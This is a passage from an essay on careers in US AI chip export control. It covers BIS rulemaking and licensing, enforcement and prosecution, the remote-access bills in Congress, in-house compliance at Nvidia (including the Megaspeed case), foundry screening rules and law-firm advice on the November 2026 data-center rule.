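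In November 2022, while BIS was still taking comments on that year's rule, Nvidia began offering the A800, which fell below the rule's limits. BIS needed a measure that chip designers couldn't avoid so easily, and it settled on total processing performance and performance density. Engineers can work out such a formula, but policy analysts have to turn it into regulatory text and change every other provision that depends on it, including the license requirements, the exceptions and the foreign direct product rule.

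Lawyers from the Office of Chief Counsel for Industry and Security work on the draft with them. The office is part of the Commerce Department's Office of General Counsel, so its lawyers advise BIS without reporting to the head of BIS. They check that ECRA authorizes each provision and that a new definition doesn't accidentally change another rule that uses the same word. They also settle practical points, such as what happens to chips already on a plane when the rule takes effect. If they refuse to clear the draft, BIS has to change it or persuade a more senior lawyer.

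Commerce then consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. ECRA requires consultation but not agreement, so Commerce could in theory publish a rule over an objection. In practice, a department that objects strongly can delay the rule by taking the dispute to the White House.

A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote but can only remove one unanimously. A lawyer at any of these departments can therefore keep a company on the list by persuading a single voting official to oppose its removal, at least until someone appeals to a higher committee.

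The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews any rule it considers significant, normally within 90 days, and sends it to other interested agencies. This gives trade and economic officials a chance to object. ECRA also requires advance notice and an explanation of the change to the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs Committees.

BIS released the rule on October 17, 2023, and the Federal Register published it eight days later. Most of it took effect on November 17, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that the license requirement applied immediately to its most powerful data center chips, including the A800 and H800. BIS published corrections to the rule the following April.

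BIS can also skip most of this process by sending a company a letter that imposes a license requirement on it alone. It did this in April 2025 for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rule. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it could no longer use. Such a letter can therefore have a larger immediate effect than a regulation. It is also easy to undo, and the administration agreed to license the H20 about three months later.

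### Why courts rarely review BIS rules

Most agencies write rules knowing that a company can sue them under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. A judge can set aside a rule if the agency misread its statute, ignored important evidence or failed to explain itself. ECRA lets BIS skip public comment and also exempts it from the act's provisions on court review, so a chipmaker can't ask a court to strike down the 4,800 TPP threshold as arbitrary.

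A company can still argue that BIS went completely beyond its powers under ECRA, but this rarely works. The Supreme Court compared this type of claim to a "Hail Mary pass" in a 2025 nuclear licensing case, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*. Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, made such a claim after BIS put it on the Entity List in 2020 over alleged forced labor. It argued that ECRA doesn't allow listings for human rights abuses. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing, because the company had to show an extreme error, not just a better reading of the statute.

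Constitutional claims have had somewhat more success. Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged export limits on encryption software in the 1990s, and in 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. If BIS tried to stop developers from publishing model weights, the developers would probably make a similar argument.

These limits make legal advice inside the government more important. If an ordinary agency's lawyers approve a weak legal theory, a court may correct the mistake a year or two later. But Commerce's lawyers are often the last serious legal check on a theory, and the public may never see the ones they reject.

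But the limits also take away a government lawyer's most persuasive warning, that the agency will lose in court, so a political appointee who wants to go ahead anyway has less to fear. A February 2025 executive order also forbids executive branch employees, including agency lawyers, to advance a legal position on behalf of the United States that contradicts the President's or the Attorney General's. The lawyers' influence therefore depends on whether their superiors care about following the law even when it is hard to enforce.

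### Licensing officers and policy analysts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't require a law degree for most of its policy and licensing jobs, although many lawyers hold them. One BIS vacancy notice is for a director of the division that licenses chemical, biological and nuclear items. The director sets the criteria for reviewing applications, decides which cases go to a higher level, and represents the division in interagency meetings. Applicants need US citizenship, a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive intelligence, and relevant experience, but they don't need a degree. A director in chip licensing presumably does similar work.

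For some technical jobs, an engineering background matters more than legal training. Another Bureau of Industry and Security notice, for a computer engineer in the office that handles technology supply chains, requires an engineering degree or equivalent training. The duties include developing regulatory policy and writing the technical parts of guidelines.

Licensing officers use their own judgment most in case-by-case review. If a company applies to sell H200s to a Chinese cloud provider, an officer has to decide whether the provider's plan for keeping out prohibited remote users is believable, what further evidence to ask for, and which conditions to recommend, such as regular reports on the provider's customers or a ban on moving the chips to another building.

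A license's conditions bind only the company that gets it, but officers can reuse wording that has worked before. An officer can also delay an application by returning it with questions, which may lose the company the sale if the buyer has another supplier. She can't do much about a presumption of denial or an instruction from BIS's leaders to approve.

### Agents and the lawyers who bring administrative cases

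BIS has its own special agents, who can carry guns, make arrests, issue subpoenas and detain shipments. An agent might start with a tip that a reseller in Malaysia has ordered far more servers than its building can power. She would collect the invoices and shipping records, interview the seller, and ask officials abroad to check whether the servers are there. Stopping a shipment at an airport is probably the most direct way anyone in these jobs can keep chips from a particular buyer, but it works only if the agent learns about the shipment in time.

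If the evidence shows a violation, the government can bring an administrative case, a criminal case or both. The Commerce lawyers who advise on rules also bring BIS's administrative cases. They usually send the company a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations, and then negotiate a settlement. If the talks fail, the case goes to an administrative law judge, who holds a hearing and recommends a decision. The head of BIS can accept, change or reject that recommendation.

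The maximum fine is roughly $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar a company from taking part in any export subject to the EAR, which can be worse than a fine for a business that depends on American technology. BIS can impose such a ban for up to 180 days without hearing from the company first if the order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation.

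Commerce's lawyers have some freedom to choose their legal theories in these cases. The $140 million settlement of July 2025 relied on what an exporter had reason to know, which showed other exporters that BIS was willing to use that part of its definition of knowledge. Companies usually settle, so judges rarely test such theories, and the published settlements become a guide to what BIS expects.

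### What a prosecutor must prove

The Justice Department's National Security Division handles export crimes with US attorneys' offices. Department policy requires those offices to get the division's approval before they bring export charges, so a small group of lawyers in Washington can stop a case anywhere in the country.

Suppose a broker in California sends H100s to Shenzhen in boxes labeled as gaming equipment. To convict him under ECRA, a prosecutor has to prove four things beyond a reasonable doubt:

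1. The broker exported the chips, tried to, or helped or conspired with someone else to do so.
2. The chips needed a license for that destination, buyer or use.
3. Nobody had obtained the license.
4. The broker acted willfully.

A BIS licensing official usually supplies the evidence on whether the chips needed a license. Willfulness is much harder to prove, and defendants often contest it even when they admit the shipment. In *Bryan v. United States*, a 1998 case about unlicensed gun sales, the Supreme Court held that a willful violation generally requires proof that the defendant knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew which law he was breaking. Appeals courts have generally taken the same approach to export crimes, so a broker who knew his shipment was illegal can be guilty even if he has never heard of ECCN 3A090.

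Prosecutors normally prove willfulness with circumstantial evidence, such as false labels, shell companies, or messages about avoiding customs. If the broker told his supplier in Texas that the chips were going to a university in Ohio, and she believed him, she hasn't committed this crime. BIS might still fine her, because many civil violations don't require knowledge.

The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. Companies face the same maximum fine, and a court can order defendants to forfeit their profits. Most sentences are much shorter. Prosecutors can also add charges such as smuggling, which carries up to 10 years, or money laundering, which can carry up to 20.

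Prosecutors have a lot of control over individual defendants but very little over the rules. They can decline a case, offer a plea deal, or insist on a compliance program as part of a company's settlement. They can't prosecute a lawful sale, even if they think it is dangerous. Their superiors can block a case they want to bring, and the President can pardon someone they have convicted.

### Counsel to congressional committees

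Only Congress can change ECRA itself. The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee are mainly responsible for export control law. Their lawyers meet with agencies and companies, negotiate with the other party's staff, and decide what a bill should do. The nonpartisan Office of the Legislative Counsel usually writes the formal text from their instructions.

Congressional committee lawyers also help oversee BIS. ECRA keeps license applications confidential, but the chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee can demand them, so a counsel who knows what to ask for can find out which chip sales BIS has approved. Committees can also call witnesses. On December 3, 2026, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling. It also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily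 on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

#### The gap in ECRA and the Remote Access Security Act

ECRA gives the government power over exports, reexports, transfers within foreign countries and certain activities of Americans. None of these clearly covers an engineer in Shanghai who logs in to a server in Virginia. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces the problem to three BIS advisory opinions:

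- **2009:** A company that rents out computing power is not the exporter of what its customers create with it and send abroad.
- **2011:** A cloud provider doesn't need licenses for its foreign IT staff just because customers store controlled data on its network.
- **2014:** Letting customers use software in the cloud without downloading it is not an export.

Latham & Watkins credits the 2014 opinion with allowing online software services to grow quickly, because companies didn't have to treat every customer's use as a possible export. A few officials shaped an industry with a letter, which supports the case for government work. But they were not thinking about frontier AI, and after the 2022 controls, Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could generally still rent them in other countries.

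The Remote Access Security Act would let the government control and license remote access under ECRA. It defines remote access as a foreign person using a network to access an item under US jurisdiction from a different location. The Commerce Secretary would also have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The definition covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis." Those words seem to describe the foreign user's state of mind, but the harder problem is how much a cloud company has to know about its customer. BIS would have to settle that in regulations and also decide which items and customers need a license, which the House bill leaves to the agency. The Senate version's definition is more specific about AI and mentions training models that can help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations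 or surveillance that undermines human rights. Even if a bill passes, then, Commerce would still have to do much of the important drafting.

The House first passed a version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. Lawler used suspension of the rules (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority and doesn't allow floor amendments, so members had to accept or reject the text that he and the committee had prepared.

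In November 2026, BIS regulated remote access through its new end-use control on foreign data centers, without waiting for the Senate to act. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, had stated that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access, and McCormick himself had argued that BIS had no authority to require a license for it.

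BIS's lawyers appear to have worked around the gap by controlling the movement and use of the physical chip, which ECRA clearly covers, and treating the rental business as the restricted use. This approach is much harder to apply to chips that never leave the United States. A company could challenge it in court but would face the same difficult standard as Changji Esquel. Lawyers inside the agency achieved part of what Congress had been trying to do for more than two years.

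#### Where the pending bills stand

Congress often attaches export control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. In October 2025 the Senate voted 77 to 20 for a version that included the GAIN AI Act, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling abroad. The White House reportedly opposed it after Nvidia complained, according to The Star's *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms* (2025). The final bill left it out, so the work of the lawyers who drafted it did not change the law.

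Chip legislation has a better chance this year. On December 3, 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three chip bills to the defense bill. Faisal reports that his was the last approval needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed. As of December 4, the bills stood as follows:

| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS explicit power over remote access | Passed the House; not law. Related language is in the AI Overwatch Act |
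| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Cleared for the defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require checks on where exported AI chips are | Cleared for the defense bill |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines in China | Cleared for the defense bill |
| BIS License Administration Enhancement Act | Change how BIS reviews controls and licenses | Introduced in the Senate in June 2026; not among the three cleared bills |

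The AI Overwatch Act would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. Before approving licenses for less advanced AI chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the sales would not reduce American supply or help unauthorized users get remote access, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), the bill's sponsor. BIS already asks applicants for similar promises, but the bill would make the department itself responsible for them.

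The Chip Security Act shows how much can depend on a few words. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give Commerce up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and one option is "periodic" inspections at the buyer's site. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out that a smuggler could prepare for inspections held on a regular schedule. "Periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits, so Commerce could fix this when it writes the regulations.

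The same version requires checks only "to the maximum extent practicable," using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. This gives chipmakers a good reason to argue now that the checks aren't feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster also says they never put this in writing. A committee lawyer who got a written answer would make it much harder for the company to claim later that tracking was impossible.

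The June 2026 bill on BIS licensing, from Senators Kevin Cramer (R-ND) and Andy Kim (D-NJ), both members of the Banking Committee, would increase BIS's funding and create technical committees to review controls on chips, AI and other technologies, with new members every three years. It would also require Commerce to report to Congress within 120 days on a 2025 rule against AI chip smuggling (Bennet, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*). These provisions could improve the advice BIS gets, but officials would still make licensing decisions.

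## The case for working at chipmakers and cloud companies

Government lawyers see only some of the sales their rules cover. Until November 2026, a cloud company in Malaysia with a Malaysian parent could buy thousands of Nvidia's best chips without anyone applying for a license, and servers built in Taiwan could reach Kuala Lumpur without passing through a US port. The seller knew about such a sale from the start, while BIS might learn of it months later from a tip.

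People who favor working inside a company argue that its lawyers can find out who wants the chips, where the money comes from and whether the buyer's data center exists yet. They can also stop a sale just because the answers bother them. A private seller can turn away almost any customer, whereas officials generally need legal grounds to block a sale. While AI chips are scarce, a refusal also costs the company little, because someone else will buy the chips.

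Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, used this power in 2025. He put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, on Nvidia's "no-sell" list after it refused Nvidia access to its Malaysian facilities for compliance checks, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026). Megaspeed wasn't on the Entity List, and a House committee chairman later asked Teter why Nvidia had stopped selling to it, as excerpted in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation of the company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says there is no evidence that anyone diverted chips.

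Megaspeed is the best-documented example of what a chipmaker's lawyers do, and much of it counts against the people making this case.

### The work, from design to delivery

#### Classifying chips and designing around thresholds

The work begins before the chip exists. Engineers give the lawyer a planned speed and silicon area, and she works out which ECCN will apply. For a chip meant for Chinese data centers, it isn't enough to stay out of 3A090.a. A second paragraph, 3A090.b, covers weaker chips that meet either of two tests:

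- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia's H20 shows how closely a company can design to these limits. It performs about 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368, about 1% below the first test's limit. Nvidia used the same 814-square-millimeter silicon as in the H100 but made it slower, which lowered the density to 2.9 and put the chip below the second test's limit too.

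The classification was correct, but it protected the product only until BIS's letter of April 2025. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had warned in December 2023 that she would control any chip redesigned around a threshold to give China AI capability. A lawyer who took that warning seriously could have told the product team that a legal chip might not stay legal for long. But the lawyer could not have made the team act on that advice, and a lawyer at this stage is mostly helping the company sell as much computing power as the rules allow.

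#### Screening buyers and their owners

In a know-your-customer check, a seller finds out who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. Software compares the names of the buyer, its directors and its shippers with the government's lists. Someone then has to trace ownership up to the ultimate parent, in case it is headquartered in China. Finally, the seller checks whether the order is plausible. A company that orders $200 million of servers should have a building, a power contract, customers and a way to pay.

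Megaspeed became an Nvidia customer about three years ago. A committee aide told Teter that it had no reported revenue then and that its ownership had passed to an apparent shell company days earlier. Teter agreed that Nvidia's review "did not find any red flags," The Straits Times reports. That conclusion is hard to defend, because BIS's general guidance already listed a customer with little or no business background as a warning sign. The license requirement based on a buyer's headquarters was also new that year, so a sudden change of owner should have mattered a great deal. Ganguly (2026, *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*) used corporate records to connect the company to past Chinese state investment. Past investment doesn't prove who controls a company today, but it would have given Nvidia's lawyers a reason to ask who controlled Megaspeed.

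#### Writing resale and audit terms into contracts

Export law binds a foreign buyer in theory, but a contract gives the seller rights it can use quickly. Typical terms forbid resale without consent, require the buyer to name the building where the chips will be kept, and let the seller inspect them. The contract should also let the seller suspend deliveries on suspicion alone, without paying damages.

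Nvidia often has no contract with the company that ends up using its chips. It sells to server makers, which sell to data centers, sometimes through another reseller. Its lawyers therefore have to require each buyer to impose the same terms on the next, and they have to tell every buyer when Nvidia cuts off a company. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, indicated that Nvidia may not have told them when it blocked Megaspeed, according to *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the date when Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company. If other sellers supplied those chips, notifying server makers might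 have done more to keep them from Megaspeed than the block itself.

#### Handling warning signs

When a salesperson or an automated check finds something odd in an order, the lawyer holds the order and asks questions. She records the answers, because BIS may later want to know why she believed them. If she can't resolve the doubt, she can refuse the sale, or give BIS the facts and apply for a license.

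A chipmaker usually has no duty to tell the government about a suspicious customer. American banks do, and they must also appoint a compliance officer, which export law doesn't require of chipmakers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that if Nvidia were a bank, its regulator would be removing executives (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia’s interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance*). Nvidia did not tell the government that it had blocked Megaspeed, although Teter separately asked BIS officials about their investigation. Refusing a sale without reporting it protects the company, but the customer can try another seller. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require sellers to report credible signs of diversion.

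The Commerce and Justice Departments say the block came in June 2025, when American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed, but Teter remembers ordering it in October. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026), a newsletter account of the transcript, adds that someone told Nvidia's inspectors that Malaysian authorities were carrying out their own inspection and wanted the equipment left in place. On either date, Nvidia acted when governments were already looking at the customer, whereas the case for in-house work depends on companies noticing first.

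#### Applying for licenses

When a sale needs a license, the company's lawyer assembles the chip's specifications, the buyer's ownership records, a statement of how the buyer will use the chips, and a plan for keeping other users out. She negotiates the conditions with BIS, then has to persuade the buyer to accept them.

This gave Teter more influence over policy than most government lawyers have. In early 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, sent him proposed conditions for selling H200s to China. Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly other Chinese companies, combined their edits and sent them back. He then joined a call with several US agencies to explain what the buyers would accept. The House Foreign Affairs Committee describes this as Chinese military companies helping to write American security rules. A kinder reading is that BIS wanted conditions buyers could meet,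 and the seller was the obvious company to ask.

Still, Teter was speaking for the buyers. Representative Ro Khanna asked him about a reported Nvidia proposal to apply some customer-screening requirements only to purchases of $1 billion or more. Teter couldn't recall the final figure, but said that closer checks on smaller users might lead cloud companies to reject the terms, Evans reports. A different lawyer in his job might have argued for a lower threshold, but she would have been arguing against her own employer's sale.

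#### Checking chips after delivery

Companies also send people to count chips and compare serial numbers with shipping records. Nvidia says it will continue these visits to customer sites. The visits produce ambiguous results because a missing chip may be in a repair shop. Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have taken a failure to locate as many as 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Fifty B200s have about the same TPP as 114 H100s, which is little compared with a large data center but enough to be useful to a research team. Teter also knew of no company checks on the whereabouts of the H200s that Nvidia shipped to China before sales there stopped.

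Teter told the committees that chips have no built-in tracking and compared them to laptops, or to the Toyota trucks that ended up with ISIS. But in 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The software estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server answers within two milliseconds, the signal had at most one millisecond to travel each way, so the server is within roughly 200 kilometers of the computer that contacted it.

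Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can show that a chip is still near Kuala Lumpur, but not who is renting it. It covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia sells millions of data center chips a year, so most are not covered. If a smuggler unplugs a server, the software can only show that the server has stopped reporting, and a person at Nvidia has to decide what to do.

Buyers may accept such terms if they get chips in return. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server reseller International Computer Concepts, said his company would adopt the software if that helped customers in Malaysia get approval. He also complained that honest customers who had already passed screening now face another layer of compliance (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

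### A foundry's duty to examine chip designers

TSMC's lawyers have a different problem, because the foundry may not know what a customer's finished chip will do or who will get it. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors and found silicon that TSMC had made, even though TSMC could not lawfully supply Huawei. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose chip apparently matched the silicon. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

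BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that makes foundries assume the worst. When a foundry exports a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometer process, or a more advanced one, it must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. The foundry can overcome the presumption in either of two main ways:

- **The designer:** BIS has approved the company that designed the chip, or the company qualifies for temporary status while BIS considers its application.
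- **The transistor count:** The foundry, or a packaging company that BIS has approved, confirms that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The packaging must take place outside Macau and the D:5 countries.

The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a recent phone processor has about 20 billion, so the transistor count separates most phone chips from data center chips without anyone having to trust the designer. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors use, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

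A foundry lawyer vets chip designers, makes sure somebody checks the transistor counts, and reports to BIS on customers with temporary status. She can stop a chip before it is made. Given TSMC's market share, a handful of people there can probably affect more computing power than the lawyers at any single cloud company. But the rule has also taken away some of foundry lawyers' discretion, so a competent replacement would reach the same answer more often than before.

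### Export questions at an AI developer

A lawyer at an AI developer spends more time on people than on shipments. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Permanent residents and people with asylum are exempt. If the developer is designing its own AI chip and employs a Chinese engineer on a work visa, it may need a license before he can open some of the design files. He can usually work with the company's unpublished model weights, because they most likely fall into EAR99. A visiting researcher who still has a post at a Chinese university on the Entity List is a harder case, because giving him the weights could amount to giving them to the university.

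The company's lawyer uses those answers to set file permissions. The company can't avoid the problem by hiring only citizens, because federal law restricts discrimination based on citizenship. In 2023, General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export compliance checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

Putting a model's weights on a server in Abu Dhabi is an export even if no customer can download them, so the developer's counsel has to know who operates the data center and which of its staff could copy the files. If the developer or a cloud company rents out computing power from chips abroad, its counsel also has to identify the customers' parent companies, because of the November 2026 control on remote computing.

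A developer can go further than the law requires. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned by firms from China and other unsupported countries, wherever those companies operate. An executive estimated the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. No export rule required this policy, and no official could have ordered it quickly. But the company's leaders had to agree to it, and a lawyer who recommended the same policy at a less willing company would probably have been overruled.

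### Whether in-house counsel can refuse a deal

The objection to this is that companies employ lawyers to help them sell. A lawyer who blocks too many deals may lose her bonus or her job, and outsiders rarely find out about the ones she lets through.

Teter's testimony suggests that Nvidia's general counsel could drop a large customer without permission but could not keep the company out of a market. By his account, he ordered the Megaspeed block himself and told Huang "right away." But he also called Huang the company's "ultimate policymaker" and said that Huang decided in December 2025 to seek licenses for the H200, Evans reports.

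It was also unclear who was responsible for export compliance overall. Lawmakers said Huang had told them that "the buck stopped" with Teter, according to ABC News' *Nvidia general counsel faces questions from lawmakers about export controls* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had the impression after the two interviews that nobody was in charge.

#### Nvidia's new committee and posts

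Nvidia changed its arrangements twice in November 2026:

| Date | Who handles export compliance | Whom they report to |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Executives, including the general counsel, each in their own area; no chief compliance officer | The chief executive; a board governance committee oversees trade compliance |
| November 17 | The existing National Security and Global Trade Compliance teams | A new board committee and, for daily operations, interim chief executive Colette Kress |
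| November 30 | A new chief compliance officer, who will oversee all compliance | The chief executive and the board |

Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs the new National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee of NVIDIA's board, and Stephen Neal and John Dabiri are members. According to NVIDIA, the committee will meet at least quarterly, sometimes without management, and will hire its own outside experts.

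Nvidia announced two other senior jobs on November 30, a chief security officer and a vice president for global intelligence and national security. Both will report to the chief executive. The vice president's team will examine the risks of Nvidia's products, services and customers and deal with intelligence agencies. Nvidia says the team has previous government experience.

By then Huang was chief executive again, having resigned earlier in the month and returned after 11 days. He has acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, and an independent panel was still investigating when the board brought him back. The compliance chief will therefore answer partly to the person whose dealings most need an independent check. John Busenbark, a management professor at Notre Dame, told Reuters that the job is "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive" (*Nvidia puts new compliance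 chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). He suspects it may even give Huang more freedom by creating an appearance of monitoring. Nvidia did not respond when Reuters asked why all three officers report to Huang.

Adrian Balfour, the founder of the advisory firm Envorso, defended the arrangement in the same story. He said it is normal for a compliance officer to report to both the chief executive and the board, and that the important question is who can hire and fire the officer and set their pay.

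Balfour's test is better. Reuters described the November 30 announcement as a change from an earlier plan to route the role through a committee, but the earlier plan also had the compliance teams reporting to the chief executive for daily operations. Nvidia dropped the explicit promise of a direct line to three named directors. That matters much more if Huang can fire the compliance chief on his own than if only the board can.

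#### What gives a lawyer the power to say no

A compliance lawyer needs the practical power to hold an order, ideally through a system that won't release a shipment without her approval. Any override should require a written decision by a senior executive, with a copy to the board. Directors, not the head of sales, should set her pay, and none of it should depend on revenue. Stock is harder to deal with, because at a chipmaker it may be most of a senior lawyer's pay, and its value rises with sales even if her bonus doesn't.

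She also needs to meet directors without executives in the room. Legal ethics rules help a little, because her client is the company, not its chief executive. In most states, a lawyer who knows that an executive plans a crime likely to do the company serious harm must generally report the plan to higher authority in the company, and to the board if necessary. Prosecutors evaluating a compliance program also ask who sets the compliance officers' pay and whether those officers can reach the board directly, so she can present all of these demands as protection for the company.

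The server maker Super Micro shows why access to the board matters. It knows more than Nvidia does about where its machines go, because it builds them and sells them to customers. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people tied to the company, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. One of the three has pleaded guilty. If the charges against the co-founder are true, a compliance lawyer with suspicions would have needed both better information about customers and a way around one of the most powerful people at the company.

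Nvidia has hired the search firm Russell Reynolds to find its compliance chief (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia hires Russell Reynolds to find its first chief compliance officer*). The successful candidate will probably have the most bargaining power in the weeks before signing, when Congress is watching and the company needs a credible hire. That is the time to get the terms on firing, pay and overrides in writing.

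## The case for working at a law firm

A partner at a law firm might advise a chipmaker, two server makers, a cloud company and the bank that lends to it, whereas Nvidia's compliance chief can stop only one company's sales. A new rule can lead all of the partner's clients to ask her the same question in the same week. People who favor this work argue that law firms give unclear export rules their practical meaning. BIS publishes a rule, the main firms publish their readings within days, and companies that have never spoken to each other begin to follow the same reading. The firms then write to BIS about the parts that don't work, and some of their suggestions end up in the next version.

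The argument is stronger in export law than in most fields because courts rarely review BIS rules. If BIS doesn't explain an unclear phrase, a judge probably won't either, and for a year or two law firms' advice to their clients determines what the phrase means in practice.

The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced the text that required a license for chips sold to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, lawyers had to decide whether the older requirement still applied. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that sellers needed licenses. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses before then. Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap in the rules.

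A firm that told clients to keep applying for licenses that year held chips back from those buyers without any help from BIS, while a firm that told clients the requirement had lapsed helped chips reach them. Legal advice is confidential, so outsiders can't tell which advice was more common, and almost nobody can measure the influence that firms plausibly had.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

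The interim final rule on remote access shows how much a firm has to work out for its clients. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, and BIS released it on November 16, 2026. It took effect three days later, and at least two large firms published long alerts that day.

The main provision, § 744.24 of the EAR, requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if the sender knows that the data center will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the summed processing performance of the chips. BIS will review applications case by case.

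Several details make the control broader than it first appears:

- **Later changes.** A data center may start serving Chinese companies above the limit after its chips have arrived. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer then needs a license.
- **Indirect access.** The control covers computing power that reaches a Chinese company through someone else.
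- **Linked data centers.** An operator has to add up the chips at sites that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, as Morrison Foerster explains.
- **Foreign products.** A server maker can't escape the control by building a covered American chip into a foreign machine in which American parts are a small share of the value.

The control doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop.

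A separate new license requirement applies to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever ends up using them. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. American-owned buyers are exempt from this requirement only, and the exemption depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company in Malaysia can receive chips without a license for the destination, but it still needs a license if it plans to rent 2,000 H100s to a company from Shenzhen.

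Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. BIS also accepts comments on the rule for 60 days. The sixtieth day is a federal holiday, so the deadline is January 19.

### A Malaysian data center with a Chinese-owned customer

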